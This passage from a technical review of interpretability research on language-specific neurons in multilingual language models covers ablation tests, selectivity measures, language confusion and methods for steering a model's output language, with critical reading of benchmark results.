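| Llama, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 37 | 38 | 31 |
| Llama, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 33 | 55 | 50 |
| Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 11 | 39 | 0 |
| Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 36 | 33 | 0 |
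| Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 24 | 48 | 0 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing neurons raises perplexity without a matching loss of task performance, while setting them to the 10th percentile clearly hurts performance. Their XNLI results fit the claim about zeroing, since zeroing LAPE neurons never lowered scores by more than 1.5 points. On XQuAD, however, it lowered scores by 9 to 33 points, and the 10th percentile was worse than zero in only two of six cases. This difference is probably due to the tasks, since a model only has to choose one of three labels in XNLI but must give an exact answer in the target language in XQuAD.

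The second half of the conclusion holds for neurons chosen by the 90th-percentile rule, where the 10th percentile was worse in all six cases. But this does not make the 10th percentile a better way to switch a neuron off. Zeroing the same neurons lowers Mistral's performance little or not at all, so the model evidently works without their output. The collapse to 0% must come from the constant value the researchers inserted. A gate activation held at −0.2 still multiplies the up-projection, so the neuron keeps adding something to the residual stream on every token.

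### Selectivity

Damage to the target language means little if every other language suffers as much. The distribution-aware study measures this by ablating each language's neurons in turn and dividing two sums:

selectivity = Σ (rise in NLL on the target language) / Σ (average rise in NLL on the other languages)

Suppose ablating a model's Hindi neurons raises NLL by 0.90 on Hindi and by an average of 0.03 on the other languages, while ablating its French neurons raises NLL by 0.30 on French and by an average of 0.01 on the others. The selectivity is (0.90 + 0.30)/(0.03 + 0.01), or 30.

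The ratio becomes unstable when the damage to other languages is close to zero. If the 0.01 in this example were 0.03, selectivity would fall from 30 to 20, although nobody would notice the difference in the model's output. The same 2,972 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B have a selectivity of 198 in one of the paper's comparisons and 274 in another, both on Wikipedia text. The figures probably differ because one is an average of separate ratios for each language. A selectivity in the hundreds is best read as "very little damage elsewhere", and the paper should report the size of the damage to the target language alongside it.

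### Ablating LAPE neurons in Llama 2

Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons that LAPE selects and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. The same pattern appeared in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. They also selected weights instead of neurons, by fine-tuning a model separately in each language and comparing which weights changed, but zeroing those weights gave no clear pattern.

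They then had Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column below is the average score in a language after zeroing the neurons of each of the other five.

| Language of the question | No change | Random neurons zeroed | Its own neurons zeroed | Another language's neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
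| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Zeroing a language's own neurons lowers its score by 1.4 points on average, while zeroing random neurons makes no difference. But zeroing another language's neurons lowers the score by 0.6 points, nearly half as much. The French score falls to 2.57 when the Spanish neurons are zeroed, almost as low as when the French ones are. This is partly because languages share neurons, and the average neuron on the list belongs to 1.5 languages. The neurons are much less language-specific when the model writes answers than the perplexity results suggest.

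The random control also does not account for how active the neurons are. LAPE's minimum firing rate selects only neurons that are unusually active in at least one language. A random neuron usually fires far less often, and zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero changes little. The control shows that the number of neurons does not explain the damage, but to show that their link to a language does, the random neurons would need to be about as active as the selected ones.

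In one example, the model was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, it still wrote about a climber who felt excited at the top, but it used Traditional characters mixed with English sentences and fragments. The change of script fits the evidence that LAPE neurons depend heavily on how a language is written.

### Ablating distribution-aware neurons

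The researchers mean-patched the single-language neurons selected by the distribution-aware method and the longer list selected by LAPE in Llama 3.1 8B. Per neuron, patching the distribution-aware method's selection did 4.9 times as much damage to the target language as patching LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+. The ablation text was separate from the text used for selection.

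Part of this advantage comes from the intervention. Mean-patching suits a method that looks for any difference between languages, because such a method also selects neurons that activate little on the target language. With zero ablation, the figures in the first table of this section give a damage ratio of about 2.4 per neuron relative to LAPE. The method's total damage is then no greater than LAPE's, with an average rise in NLL of 0.37 against 0.41 for LAPE. With mean-patching, the average rise is 1.20 for the method and 0.57 for LAPE.

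The advantage also varies between models. In Aya 23 8B, mean-patching the new neurons raises NLL by 1.57 on average, compared with 0.28 for the LAPE neurons. In Qwen3 4B the figures are 1.85 and 1.61, and patching the LAPE neurons raises NLL more in four of the seven languages.

#### Neurons on one list or both

To see which neurons cause the damage, the researchers split the two lists into three groups and mean-patched each group separately.

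| Model | Group | Neurons | Rise in NLL, target | Rise in NLL, others | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 | 203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distribution-aware only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 | 75 |
| SmolLM3 3B | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 | 3 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Both methods | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 | 239 |
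| SmolLM3 3B | Distribution-aware only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 | 204 |

In both models, only LAPE selects about four fifths of the neurons on its list. Disabling these neurons damages the target language least and other languages most. Someone who wants a small and reliable set of language neurons could use the neurons that both methods select.

Patching the groups together also does more damage than patching each one separately. In Llama, patching the 989 shared neurons raises NLL by 0.27 and patching the other 1,983 distribution-aware neurons raises it by 0.30, but patching both groups raises it by 1.20. The neurons apparently compensate for one another, so the model performs fairly well until most of them are patched. The damage from patching a neuron therefore depends on which others are patched, and a group that seems unimportant by itself may matter in combination with another.

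#### Reading comprehension and maths

The same study repeated the mean-patching on Belebele in seven languages and on MGSM in five. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in the target language, in percentage points.

| Model and test | LAPE | Zhang and colleagues | Distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Belebele | 2.75 | 1.22 | 4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM | 6.96 | 4.40 | 9.44 |
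| SmolLM3 3B, Belebele | 2.46 | 1.25 | 5.56 |
| SmolLM3 3B, MGSM | 3.60 | 0.72 | 7.76 |

Average accuracy in the other languages changed by less than 0.9 points in every case. The new neurons thus have a specific but modest effect on tasks too. In Llama, an average rise of 1.20 in NLL more than triples perplexity, yet Belebele accuracy falls only from 47% to 42%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model keeps over three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Losses are larger on MGSM, possibly because the model has to write out its reasoning in the target language, while on Belebele it only has to give the right option the highest probability.

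Chinese is an exception throughout. In Llama, patching the few neurons that the method ties to Chinese alone has no measurable effect on either test, while patching LAPE's Chinese neurons lowers the MGSM score by 8 points. Patching the neurons that Chinese shares only with Japanese raises NLL by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, an effect that testing only single-language neurons would have missed.

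#### Moving random neurons equally far

The distribution-aware method selects neurons whose values differ greatly between languages, so mean-patching changes those values a lot. Changing any neurons that much might damage the model. To check, the researchers took random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers, and shifted each by as many of its own standard deviations as the selected neuron it replaced. The average shift was between 1.6 and 2.2 standard deviations. They repeated this with three random draws.

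In Llama, shifting random neurons raised NLL on the target language by 0.013, about 1% of the 1.198 increase from shifting the selected neurons. NLL on other languages also rose by 0.013, so the effect of the random shifts was not specific to any language. In SmolLM3, NLL on the target language rose by 0.010 with random neurons and 1.395 with the selected ones.

This is a much better control than zeroing random neurons, because it changes their values substantially. But a standard deviation is a smaller absolute step for a neuron with a narrow range, so if random neurons vary less than language neurons, they also move less. Matching the size of the change in the residual stream would fix this.

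### Selecting on the gated product

All these results come from neurons that researchers selected by their gate activations, although the layer passes on the gated product. When the distribution-aware study selected neurons by the product instead, LAPE and the method of Zhang and colleagues lost 74% to 90% of their selectivity on Wikipedia text. The researchers still patched the gate activations, so the loss comes from selecting worse neurons.

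The cause is the sign of the up-projection. Suppose a neuron's gate activation is positive on 90% of Hindi tokens and 5% of English tokens, while its up-projection is positive on half of all tokens, whatever the gate does. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign:

Hindi: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.5

English: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.5

A neuron that clearly distinguishes the two languages at the gate now has the same firing rate in both. When every neuron's firing rate is close to 0.5 in all seven languages, every entropy is close to the maximum of 1.95, so the ranking depends mostly on noise.

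The distribution-aware method loses only 29% to 37%, because it also uses the size of the values. The example neuron's products cluster near zero on English tokens and spread out in both directions on Hindi tokens. Using the product for patching as well as selection reduces selectivity further, from 194 to 97 in Llama. Positive and negative products largely cancel out, so different languages have similar averages and mean-patching makes a smaller change.

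### Selecting neurons by their effect

Instead of selecting neurons by activity and testing them afterwards, researchers can select them by their effect from the start. Zhao and colleagues do this by asking how much a layer's output changes when they remove a neuron. For a feed-forward neuron the answer follows from the formula for the layer:

change = |gated product| × length of the neuron's row in W_down

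A neuron with a gated product of −0.88 and an output row of length 2 changes the layer's output by 1.76. This measure ignores the product's arbitrary sign and, unlike activation-based scores, accounts for the output weights. But it covers only the layer's own output, and a large change there may point in a direction that does not affect later layers.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) trace each neuron's contribution to the model's final prediction. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and divides it among the units of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. If two units contribute 4 and 2 to a score of 6, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Repeating this step backwards through the model gives every neuron a relevance for each text.

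Le and Li then select neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. Kurtosis measures how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance on one text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all texts. Kurtosis is an odd way to look for language neurons because it favours neurons that matter a great deal on a few texts over neurons that matter whenever the model processes the language. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, but if its relevance is 10 on half of the texts, its kurtosis is only 1.

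They tested the selected neurons in Llama 2 7B by zeroing them. The table gives accuracy on MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (similar questions in Chinese), and the Vietnamese part of Belebele. All three are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores 25%.

| Neurons zeroed | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
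| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, matched to English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, matched to Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, matched to Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Zeroing LAPE neurons never changes a score by more than 1.2 points, so CRANE finds neurons that matter more for these tests. It is less clear that they are language neurons. Zeroing the Vietnamese set removes all of the model's above-chance performance in Vietnamese, but also about half of it in English and two thirds in Chinese. Zeroing the English set removes a larger share of above-chance performance in Chinese and Vietnamese than in English. Zeroing the Chinese set lowers Chinese scores less than zeroing random neurons does.

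Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive. Their best evidence for this comes from the chat version of the model, where zeroing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 12 points in Vietnamese and by only 2 to 3 points in English and Chinese.

CRANE's relevance scores appear to find neurons that the model needs, but many of these serve several languages. LAPE scores neurons by activity and appears to find ones that distinguish languages, though the model can do without many of them when it only has to pick an answer.

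### What else the neurons carry

Even a neuron that passes an ablation test may respond to surface form, such as script or word order, rather than represent the language itself. Verma and colleagues report that neurons whose behaviour stays stable when the script or word order changes are more necessary for generating text than neurons that respond to surface form. LAPE mostly selects neurons that respond to surface form, so it may miss some of those most needed to generate text in a language.

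*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects culture neurons using text from six language communities, including proverbs, poetry and statements from surveys about values. It then excludes any neuron that LAPE links to the same language using Wikipedia text, which leaves 56.7% of the culture neurons on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the remaining neurons raises perplexity on cultural text by about 76.3% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons has a negligible effect.

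This is good evidence that a list of language neurons made from Wikipedia is incomplete, but weaker evidence that some neurons represent culture. Danish proverbs and survey statements differ from the Danish Wikipedia in both style and cultural content. A neuron that responds to informal Danish could miss LAPE's cut-off on encyclopedia articles and then count as a culture neuron. Comparing English texts about Danish customs with English texts about Persian customs would separate neurons that respond to culture from those that respond to informal Danish. The study measures only perplexity, so it does not show that the model loses any knowledge of Danish customs.

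Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for particular answers in Llama 3.1 8B. In a case study on antonyms in several languages, they found no single neuron that controlled the output language. This result is informative because the same methods did find single neurons with large effects in another task. When the model named the capital of the state containing a given city, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 made it name the state instead in most of 50 examples. The choice of language seems to be spread over many neurons, as the damage from patching several groups at once also suggests.

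### A checklist for ablation studies

Researchers who want to show that a set of neurons matters for a language should include the following:

- Several random control groups, matched by layer, number and firing rate. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used five random draws to test units that it had linked to grammar. Ablating its chosen hidden states lowered accuracy, but hardly more than ablating random ones.
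- For mean-patching, a second control that moves random neurons equally far. Results for zero ablation should appear next to those for mean-patching, since a large gap between them means that the model depends on the neurons staying quiet, or that the inserted values do the damage.
- Results for every other language, including the closest relatives of the target. An average can hide a large loss in one related language.
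- At least one task in which the model has to write in the target language, as well as perplexity and multiple-choice tests. Accuracy should be compared with chance, because a model that starts at 35% on a four-option test has only 10 points to lose.

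## Steering the output language

Language models sometimes answer in the wrong language. A user asks a question in Hindi and gets an English answer, or a Chinese word appears in the middle of a Korean sentence. Researchers call this language confusion. If language neurons and language vectors control the output language, changing them should correct these errors, so language confusion is an obvious way to test them.

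### How common the fault is

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced a benchmark for language confusion. In the simpler half of the benchmark, a model gets questions in 15 languages and should answer each in the language of the question. A classifier identifies the language of every line. Line accuracy is the share of lines in the right language, and the pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is right.

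In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) measured an average pass rate of only 36.5% for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The rate was 99.5% for English, 73% for Spanish, 11% for Vietnamese and 8% for Hindi, and most of the wrong lines were in English. A version further tuned on multilingual conversations reached 96.8%, so training can remove most of the language confusion.

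Large commercial models rarely make such mistakes. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested for Latin letters in text that should contain none, and found them in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5 and 1.06% from DeepSeek V3.1. The open model Qwen3 235B had the highest rate, at 5.07%. All five models now have successors. These rates are not comparable with the pass rates above, because the test detects only certain scripts.

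Language confusion is more common in unusual situations. *OLA* (2026) reports that when users mix Korean and English in one question, a model may start in the right language and then insert words from a third language, such as Chinese. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) describes a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that writes a few coherent sentences in French, Afrikaans or Swahili and then continues in English. Its accuracy stayed between 5% and 16% despite the switch. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that some recent models do not consistently answer in the language of the prompt.

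Rewriting the prompt can worsen results. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the average pass rate for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, fell from 65.3% on plain questions to 59.3% with a question-and-answer template and 56.1% with a worked example.

### The first wrong token

Nie and colleagues call the first token in an unintended language the confusion point. Once an English word appears, more English becomes likely. When the researchers replaced only the token at the confusion point with the one that the multilingual-tuned version of Llama 3 would have produced, the average pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, roughly halving the failures.

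They also decoded the layers with the tuned lens. In correct answers, tokens of the target language overtake English ones in the last few layers. In confused answers, English stays ahead. To find the neurons responsible, they scored each one by its direct effect on the first wrong token, w:

importance = log p(w, with the neuron's output added) − log p(w, without it)

The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the final layers. The score probably contributes to this, because it ignores effects that pass through later layers and so undervalues early neurons.

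The team then set 100 neurons to zero, choosing them in three ways. The table gives the average line accuracy over the 14 languages other than English.

| Change to Llama 3 8B | Line accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Zero the neurons that are most often important | 35.8% |
| Zero the neurons with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Zero the neurons whose importance falls most after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |
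| Multilingual tuning instead | 97.9% |

With the best choice of neurons, only Portuguese, Chinese and Italian come within five points of the multilingual-tuned model, while Japanese reaches 50% and Korean 40%. These figures do not support Nie and colleagues' conclusion that this choice matches multilingual tuning for most languages. Choosing the neurons also requires the multilingual-tuned model, and anyone who has that model could simply use it.

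The experiment is better as evidence of why Llama 3 slips into English. A hundred neurons out of roughly 459,000 account for much of this tendency. Without them, the model's accuracy on XNLI fell only from 46.4% to 44.9%. When the neurons were chosen on one set of questions, line accuracy on another set also rose, from 39.9% to 74.3%.

### Activating language neurons

Nie and colleagues remove neurons that push towards English. The more common approach is to activate neurons for the language the user wants:

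1. Select the target language's neurons, usually with LAPE.
2. Run the model on text in the target language and record each neuron's average gate activation, bᵢ.
3. While the model generates, change the activation aᵢ of each selected neuron at every token. Replacement sets aᵢ to bᵢ. Addition sets it to aᵢ + bᵢ.
4. Optionally, set the source language's neurons to zero.

Suppose a German neuron averages 0.6 on German text. If its activation on the current token is 0.1, replacing it with the average gives 0.6, and adding the average gives 0.7. If its activation is 0.9, replacement lowers it to 0.6 and addition raises it to 1.5. Addition therefore preserves the differences between tokens that replacement erases. But once the model is writing German, the neuron is already active, so addition pushes it to about twice its normal level.

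Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 70B by raising the neurons of the question's language to their average values. The table shows the share of answers in the right language and GPT-4's quality score for the answers, from 1 to 10.

| Language | Right language: before | Right language: steered | Quality: before | Quality: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.40 | 0.99 | 4.16 | 4.28 |
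| Vietnamese | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.90 | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Japanese | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 2.91 |
| Spanish | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Chinese | 0.87 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 4.57 |

The change in language is large, but the gain in quality is too small to call remarkable, as the paper does. Quality rose by 0.16 points on average and fell for Vietnamese. Steering mostly made the model give similarly good answers in the right language.

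In these tests the question was already in the target language. Answering in a different language from the question is harder. Tang and colleagues give one example, in which Llama 2 answered a Spanish question about time management in fluent Chinese after they switched off its Spanish neurons and activated its Chinese ones. The answer began with the English word "Time".

#### Replacing, adding and switching off

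Gurgurov and colleagues studied this harder task systematically in *Language Arithmetics*. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in each of the other languages. The table shows how often they succeeded using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.

| Change to the target language's neurons | Source neurons unchanged | Source neurons set to zero |
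|---|---|---|
| Replace with the target average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| Add the target average | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Add the difference between the target average and the other languages' average | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Addition beats replacement by 10 to 13 points, and switching off the source language adds another 10 to 14. Using more neurons also helps, as the best method's success rate drops to 42.3% when it uses 1% of neurons instead of 5%.

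Six questions are very few, and one-sentence answers give a language classifier little text to classify. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages because it is the same for every share of neurons from 1% to 5%, apart from a near tie. Success was highest for languages with plenty of training text, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German.

Forcing the output language may also change the content of the answer. When asked in Russian where it was from and forced to answer in German, the model produced "Ich komme aus Deutschland" ("I come from Germany"). When asked its name in French and forced to answer in Korean, it produced a common Korean name. Neither question has a correct answer for a language model, so these examples do not show that steering changes factual answers, but they are a reason to test whether it does.

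### Adding a difference-in-means vector

The second approach changes the residual stream and does not require selecting neurons. *CLaS-Bench* describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on text in the source and target languages, and average the residual stream at one layer over all tokens of each.
2. Subtract the source average from the target average. This gives the difference-in-means vector, Δ.
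3. Divide Δ by its length, ‖Δ‖, so that only its direction remains.
4. While the model generates, add this direction to the residual stream h at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + α · Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with a German average of (3, 5) and a Spanish average of (0, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Steering with a strength of 5 adds (3, 4) to the activation at every token, which moves an activation at the Spanish average to the German one. A strength of 10 would move it twice as far.

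The subtraction also suppresses the source language, so no separate step is needed to switch it off. The method in the third row of the previous table also uses a difference between averages, but apparently only on selected neurons, so its second place there is little evidence of how well the residual-stream version works.

#### Layer and strength

A user has to choose the layer and the strength together. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a strength of 1 in the early layers gives a combined score for language and relevance of over 80%. Later layers need more, and a strength of 5 works best around layer 20 of 32. A strength of 5 makes the text incoherent in an early layer but not in later ones.

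One likely reason is that the residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, so a step of fixed length changes it proportionally less in later layers. An error introduced early also passes through more layers.

These settings do not carry over to other models, so each new model needs its own search. For Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for 23 languages, *CLaS-Bench* chose layer 4 and a strength of 10. Steering Llama that strongly at such an early layer would ruin the output.

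Neuron steering leaves fewer choices, because selecting the neurons also determines the layers. On Llama, *CLaS-Bench* confirms that switching off other languages' neurons helps, and finds a slight gain from using 5% of neurons instead of 1%.

### Which method works best

*CLaS-Bench* offers the broadest comparison of these methods. It has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The model answers each question in each language once for every target language, which gives 71,680 answers per method.

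Every method gets two marks. Forcing is the share of answers that a classifier identifies as being in the target language. Relevance is a grade from another model, Qwen3 8B, which judges whether the answer is coherent and addresses the question, whatever language it is in. The final score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 · forcing · relevance / (forcing + relevance)

A method with marks of 0.95 for forcing and 0.60 for relevance scores about 0.74, slightly below their ordinary average of 0.775. The penalty grows as the two marks move apart. A method that does nothing would get about 0.03 for forcing, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. Even with 0.95 for relevance, it would score about 0.06, or 6 on the scale of 0 to 100 used below.

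| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: published average | Llama 3.1 8B: mean of the 32 scores | Aya Expanse 8B: mean of the 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.1 | 77.9 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 63.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 41.5 | 15.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 42.3 | 37.6 | – |

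The published Llama averages match the harmonic mean of average forcing and average relevance, which is higher than the mean of the languages' scores. The published Aya averages are ordinary means, so the second and third columns are comparable. The recalculation does not change the main result for Llama, where difference in means ranks first and LAPE second.

Each instruction was a single sentence, such as "Respond in German", placed after the question. Llama followed the English version only 54.8% of the time. Difference in means had a forcing score of 83.5%, but its relevance was slightly lower (85.5% against 88.5%).

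A probe learns the direction that best separates one language from the others. From layer 14 on, these probes identify the language correctly more than 99% of the time, but pushing the residual stream along the directions they learn often fails to change the output language. A direction can be good for recognising a language even if it barely affects which words the later layers produce. Difference in means works better, possibly because it follows the actual shift in activations between two languages.

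The sparse autoencoder may deserve a somewhat higher score than it got, because *CLaS-Bench* lists a steering strength of 5 for it but also reports that it worked best at 15.

#### Languages where steering fails

Llama's averages cover very different results for individual languages:

| Target language | Instruction in English | Difference in means | LAPE neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
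| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 20.8 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 | 27.4 |
| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 | 28.7 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Slovak | 83.5 | 77.7 | 65.9 |
| Danish | 80.6 | 90.1 | 53.7 |
| German | 70.6 | 95.4 | 96.5 |
| English | 7.1 | 95.9 | 98.8 |

In the first five languages, the instruction scores 66 on average and difference in means scores 30. For Tibetan, the vector scores barely higher than no intervention. These languages have little text on the web, so Llama 3.1 probably saw little of them in training. The vectors are computed from 10 million tokens per language, so a lack of text at that step is unlikely to explain the low scores. More likely, the model lacks a well-developed mechanism for producing these languages that a single direction could trigger.

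The instruction does not solve the problem for Tibetan either. It made Llama write in Tibetan 65% of the time, but relevance was only 23%. The judge, Qwen3 8B, may not read Tibetan or Maltese well, so its grades for these languages are less certain.

LAPE does much worse than difference in means for Danish, and somewhat worse for Norwegian and Slovak. All three have close relatives in the study, and LAPE tends to reject neurons that related languages share, whereas a difference in means can be useful without being unique to one language.

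Adding "Respond in English" to a question in another language almost never worked on Llama, where the forcing score was 3.7%, compared with 3.1% without the instruction. On Aya, the same instruction reached 89.1%. English still accounts for little of the gap on Llama, because leaving it out raises the instruction's average only from 63.7 to 65.5.

#### Was the comparison fair?

*CLaS-Bench* chose the layer and strength for each method from results on the benchmark itself and describes no separate set of questions for making that choice. The steering scores are therefore somewhat optimistic, but the bias is probably small because each method uses one setting for all 32 languages and tens of thousands of answers.

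A bigger problem is that *CLaS-Bench* searched over layers and strengths for steering but used only one fixed wording for each kind of instruction. An instruction at the start of the prompt, or a firmer one, might have worked better on Llama. A fairer test would tune both the steering and the instructions on half of the questions and score them on the other half. It would also try the instruction and the steering vector together, which *CLaS-Bench* does not do.

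The results for Aya are the best reason for caution. With Aya, the English instruction produces the right language 94.7% of the time, and both steering methods score lower. Steering's advantage on Llama thus seems to depend on how poorly Llama follows instructions about language.

### Getting a model out of English

Switching off a language's neurons is less simple for English than for other languages. Gurgurov and colleagues gave two models 70 English questions and switched off the neurons of one major language after another, to see which languages each model would use instead, which they call fallback languages.

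Switching off the English neurons in Llama 3.1 8B changed a few answers to Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, the answers that changed were mainly in Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. When the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons were also switched off, Russian, Arabic and Chinese became more common. With German, Russian and Arabic off too, answers appeared in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Mistral Nemo 12B behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of languages.

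This suggests that the model ranks possible output languages and moves down the ranking as the top languages become unavailable. But setting the neurons to zero was not enough to produce the effect, so the team had to use −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral. Both values are far below a gate activation's normal minimum, so they don't just switch a neuron off but make it push in a direction, and with a force, that never occurs in normal use. The order of the fallback languages may partly reflect that push.

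#### English neurons that are normally quiet

The English neurons identified in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* may explain why setting neurons to zero has so little effect. Most of them already have low activations on English text, so steering the model away from English requires activating them.

The study tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B between English and six other languages, using 400 text samples per language. It mean-patched the source language's neurons and set the target language's neurons to their average activation on text in that language. It also split the English neurons by the sign of their average activation on English text and steered with each group separately. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language.

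| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Positive average | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Negative average | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Negative average, the 68 highest-ranked | 0.76 | 0.43 |

The neurons with negative averages move the model out of English, and those with positive averages are better at moving it into English. Both groups have 68 neurons, so group size does not explain the difference. Success at moving the model out of English ranged from 0.57 for Indonesian to 0.90 for French.

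The comparison with LAPE (0.75 against 0.01) changes more than the choice of source neurons. According to its description of the procedure, the study zeroes LAPE's source neurons instead of mean-patching them, and it also uses LAPE's own neurons for the target. The comparison between the positive and negative groups (0.15 against 0.75) is better evidence because it changes only the English neurons.

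The effect also varies by model. In a related test on Qwen3 4B, steering with LAPE neurons switched English text to Chinese 90% of the time and to Japanese 99% of the time, but to each of the other four languages at most 25% of the time. Chinese is probably prominent enough in Qwen's training to make it easier to switch the model from English to Chinese.

These results can be consistent with *CLaS-Bench*, where LAPE steering into French had a forcing score of 96.6%, because only one in 32 questions there is in English. If steering failed on all the English questions and succeeded on all the others, the score would be 96.9%, so the French result is compatible with total failure from English. Chinese reached 97.4%, so steering into Chinese must have worked on some English questions. *CLaS-Bench* also uses the instruction-tuned model, which may switch out of English more readily. Since these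 models slip into English more often than any other language, any test of steering should report results for English prompts separately.

The same study shows that neurons shared between languages also matter for steering. Steering Llama from other languages into Chinese succeeded 14% of the time when it used only neurons tied to a single language. Adding the shared neurons, many of which Chinese has in common with Japanese, raised this to 76%.

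### Signs of failure

Steering can fail by leaving the language unchanged or by damaging the text, and a single score does not distinguish the two. *CLaS-Bench* measures forcing, which is how often the model switches to the target language, separately from the relevance of the answers. With difference in means, Llama switched to Maltese only 9% of the time, and relevance stayed at 73% because most of the answers were still in the language of the question. With LAPE neurons, Aya switched to Swahili 99.5% of the time, which would seem nearly perfect if measured only with a language classifier, but relevance was only 14%.

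The published sample answers show some earlier warning signs:

- Words from the target language appear in sentences that otherwise follow the source. A probe that should have turned Spanish into German produced Spanish with "und" in it.
- The word order of the source survives. Llama answered a Korean question with "Time management skills to improve:", which keeps the Korean order.
- A close relative replaces the target. Aya's steered Slovak contains Czech words. Its answers to a plain instruction do too, so this reflects the model's weak Slovak as well as the steering.
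- The text repeats itself. One steered answer to the Korean question was a loop of the same phrase.

A classifier that labels a whole answer can miss the first three. Checking line by line, as in the Language Confusion Benchmark, catches more of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is stricter and counts an answer as faulty if it contains any text in the unwanted language. Someone who reads the target language should also look at a sample, since both checks may miss a stray word or a clumsy sentence.

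### When an instruction is enough

A plain instruction should come first. It needs no access to the model's internal values, so it is the only one of these methods available to users of closed models. It is also the better choice for models that follow instructions about language, such as Aya, and for languages that are rare in the model's training data. If one wording fails, another may work, and trying it takes little effort.

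Steering is worth the extra work when the model is open, the target language is well represented in its training, and instructions to answer in that language fail too often. Examples include Llama 3.1 8B with German or Chinese as the target, and base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Difference in means is simpler to set up, since it needs only one vector per language pair at a single layer. For heavy use in several languages, multilingual tuning is likely to be more reliable than either, as the comparison with Llama 3 8B showed.

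## Using sparse autoencoder features to find and steer languages

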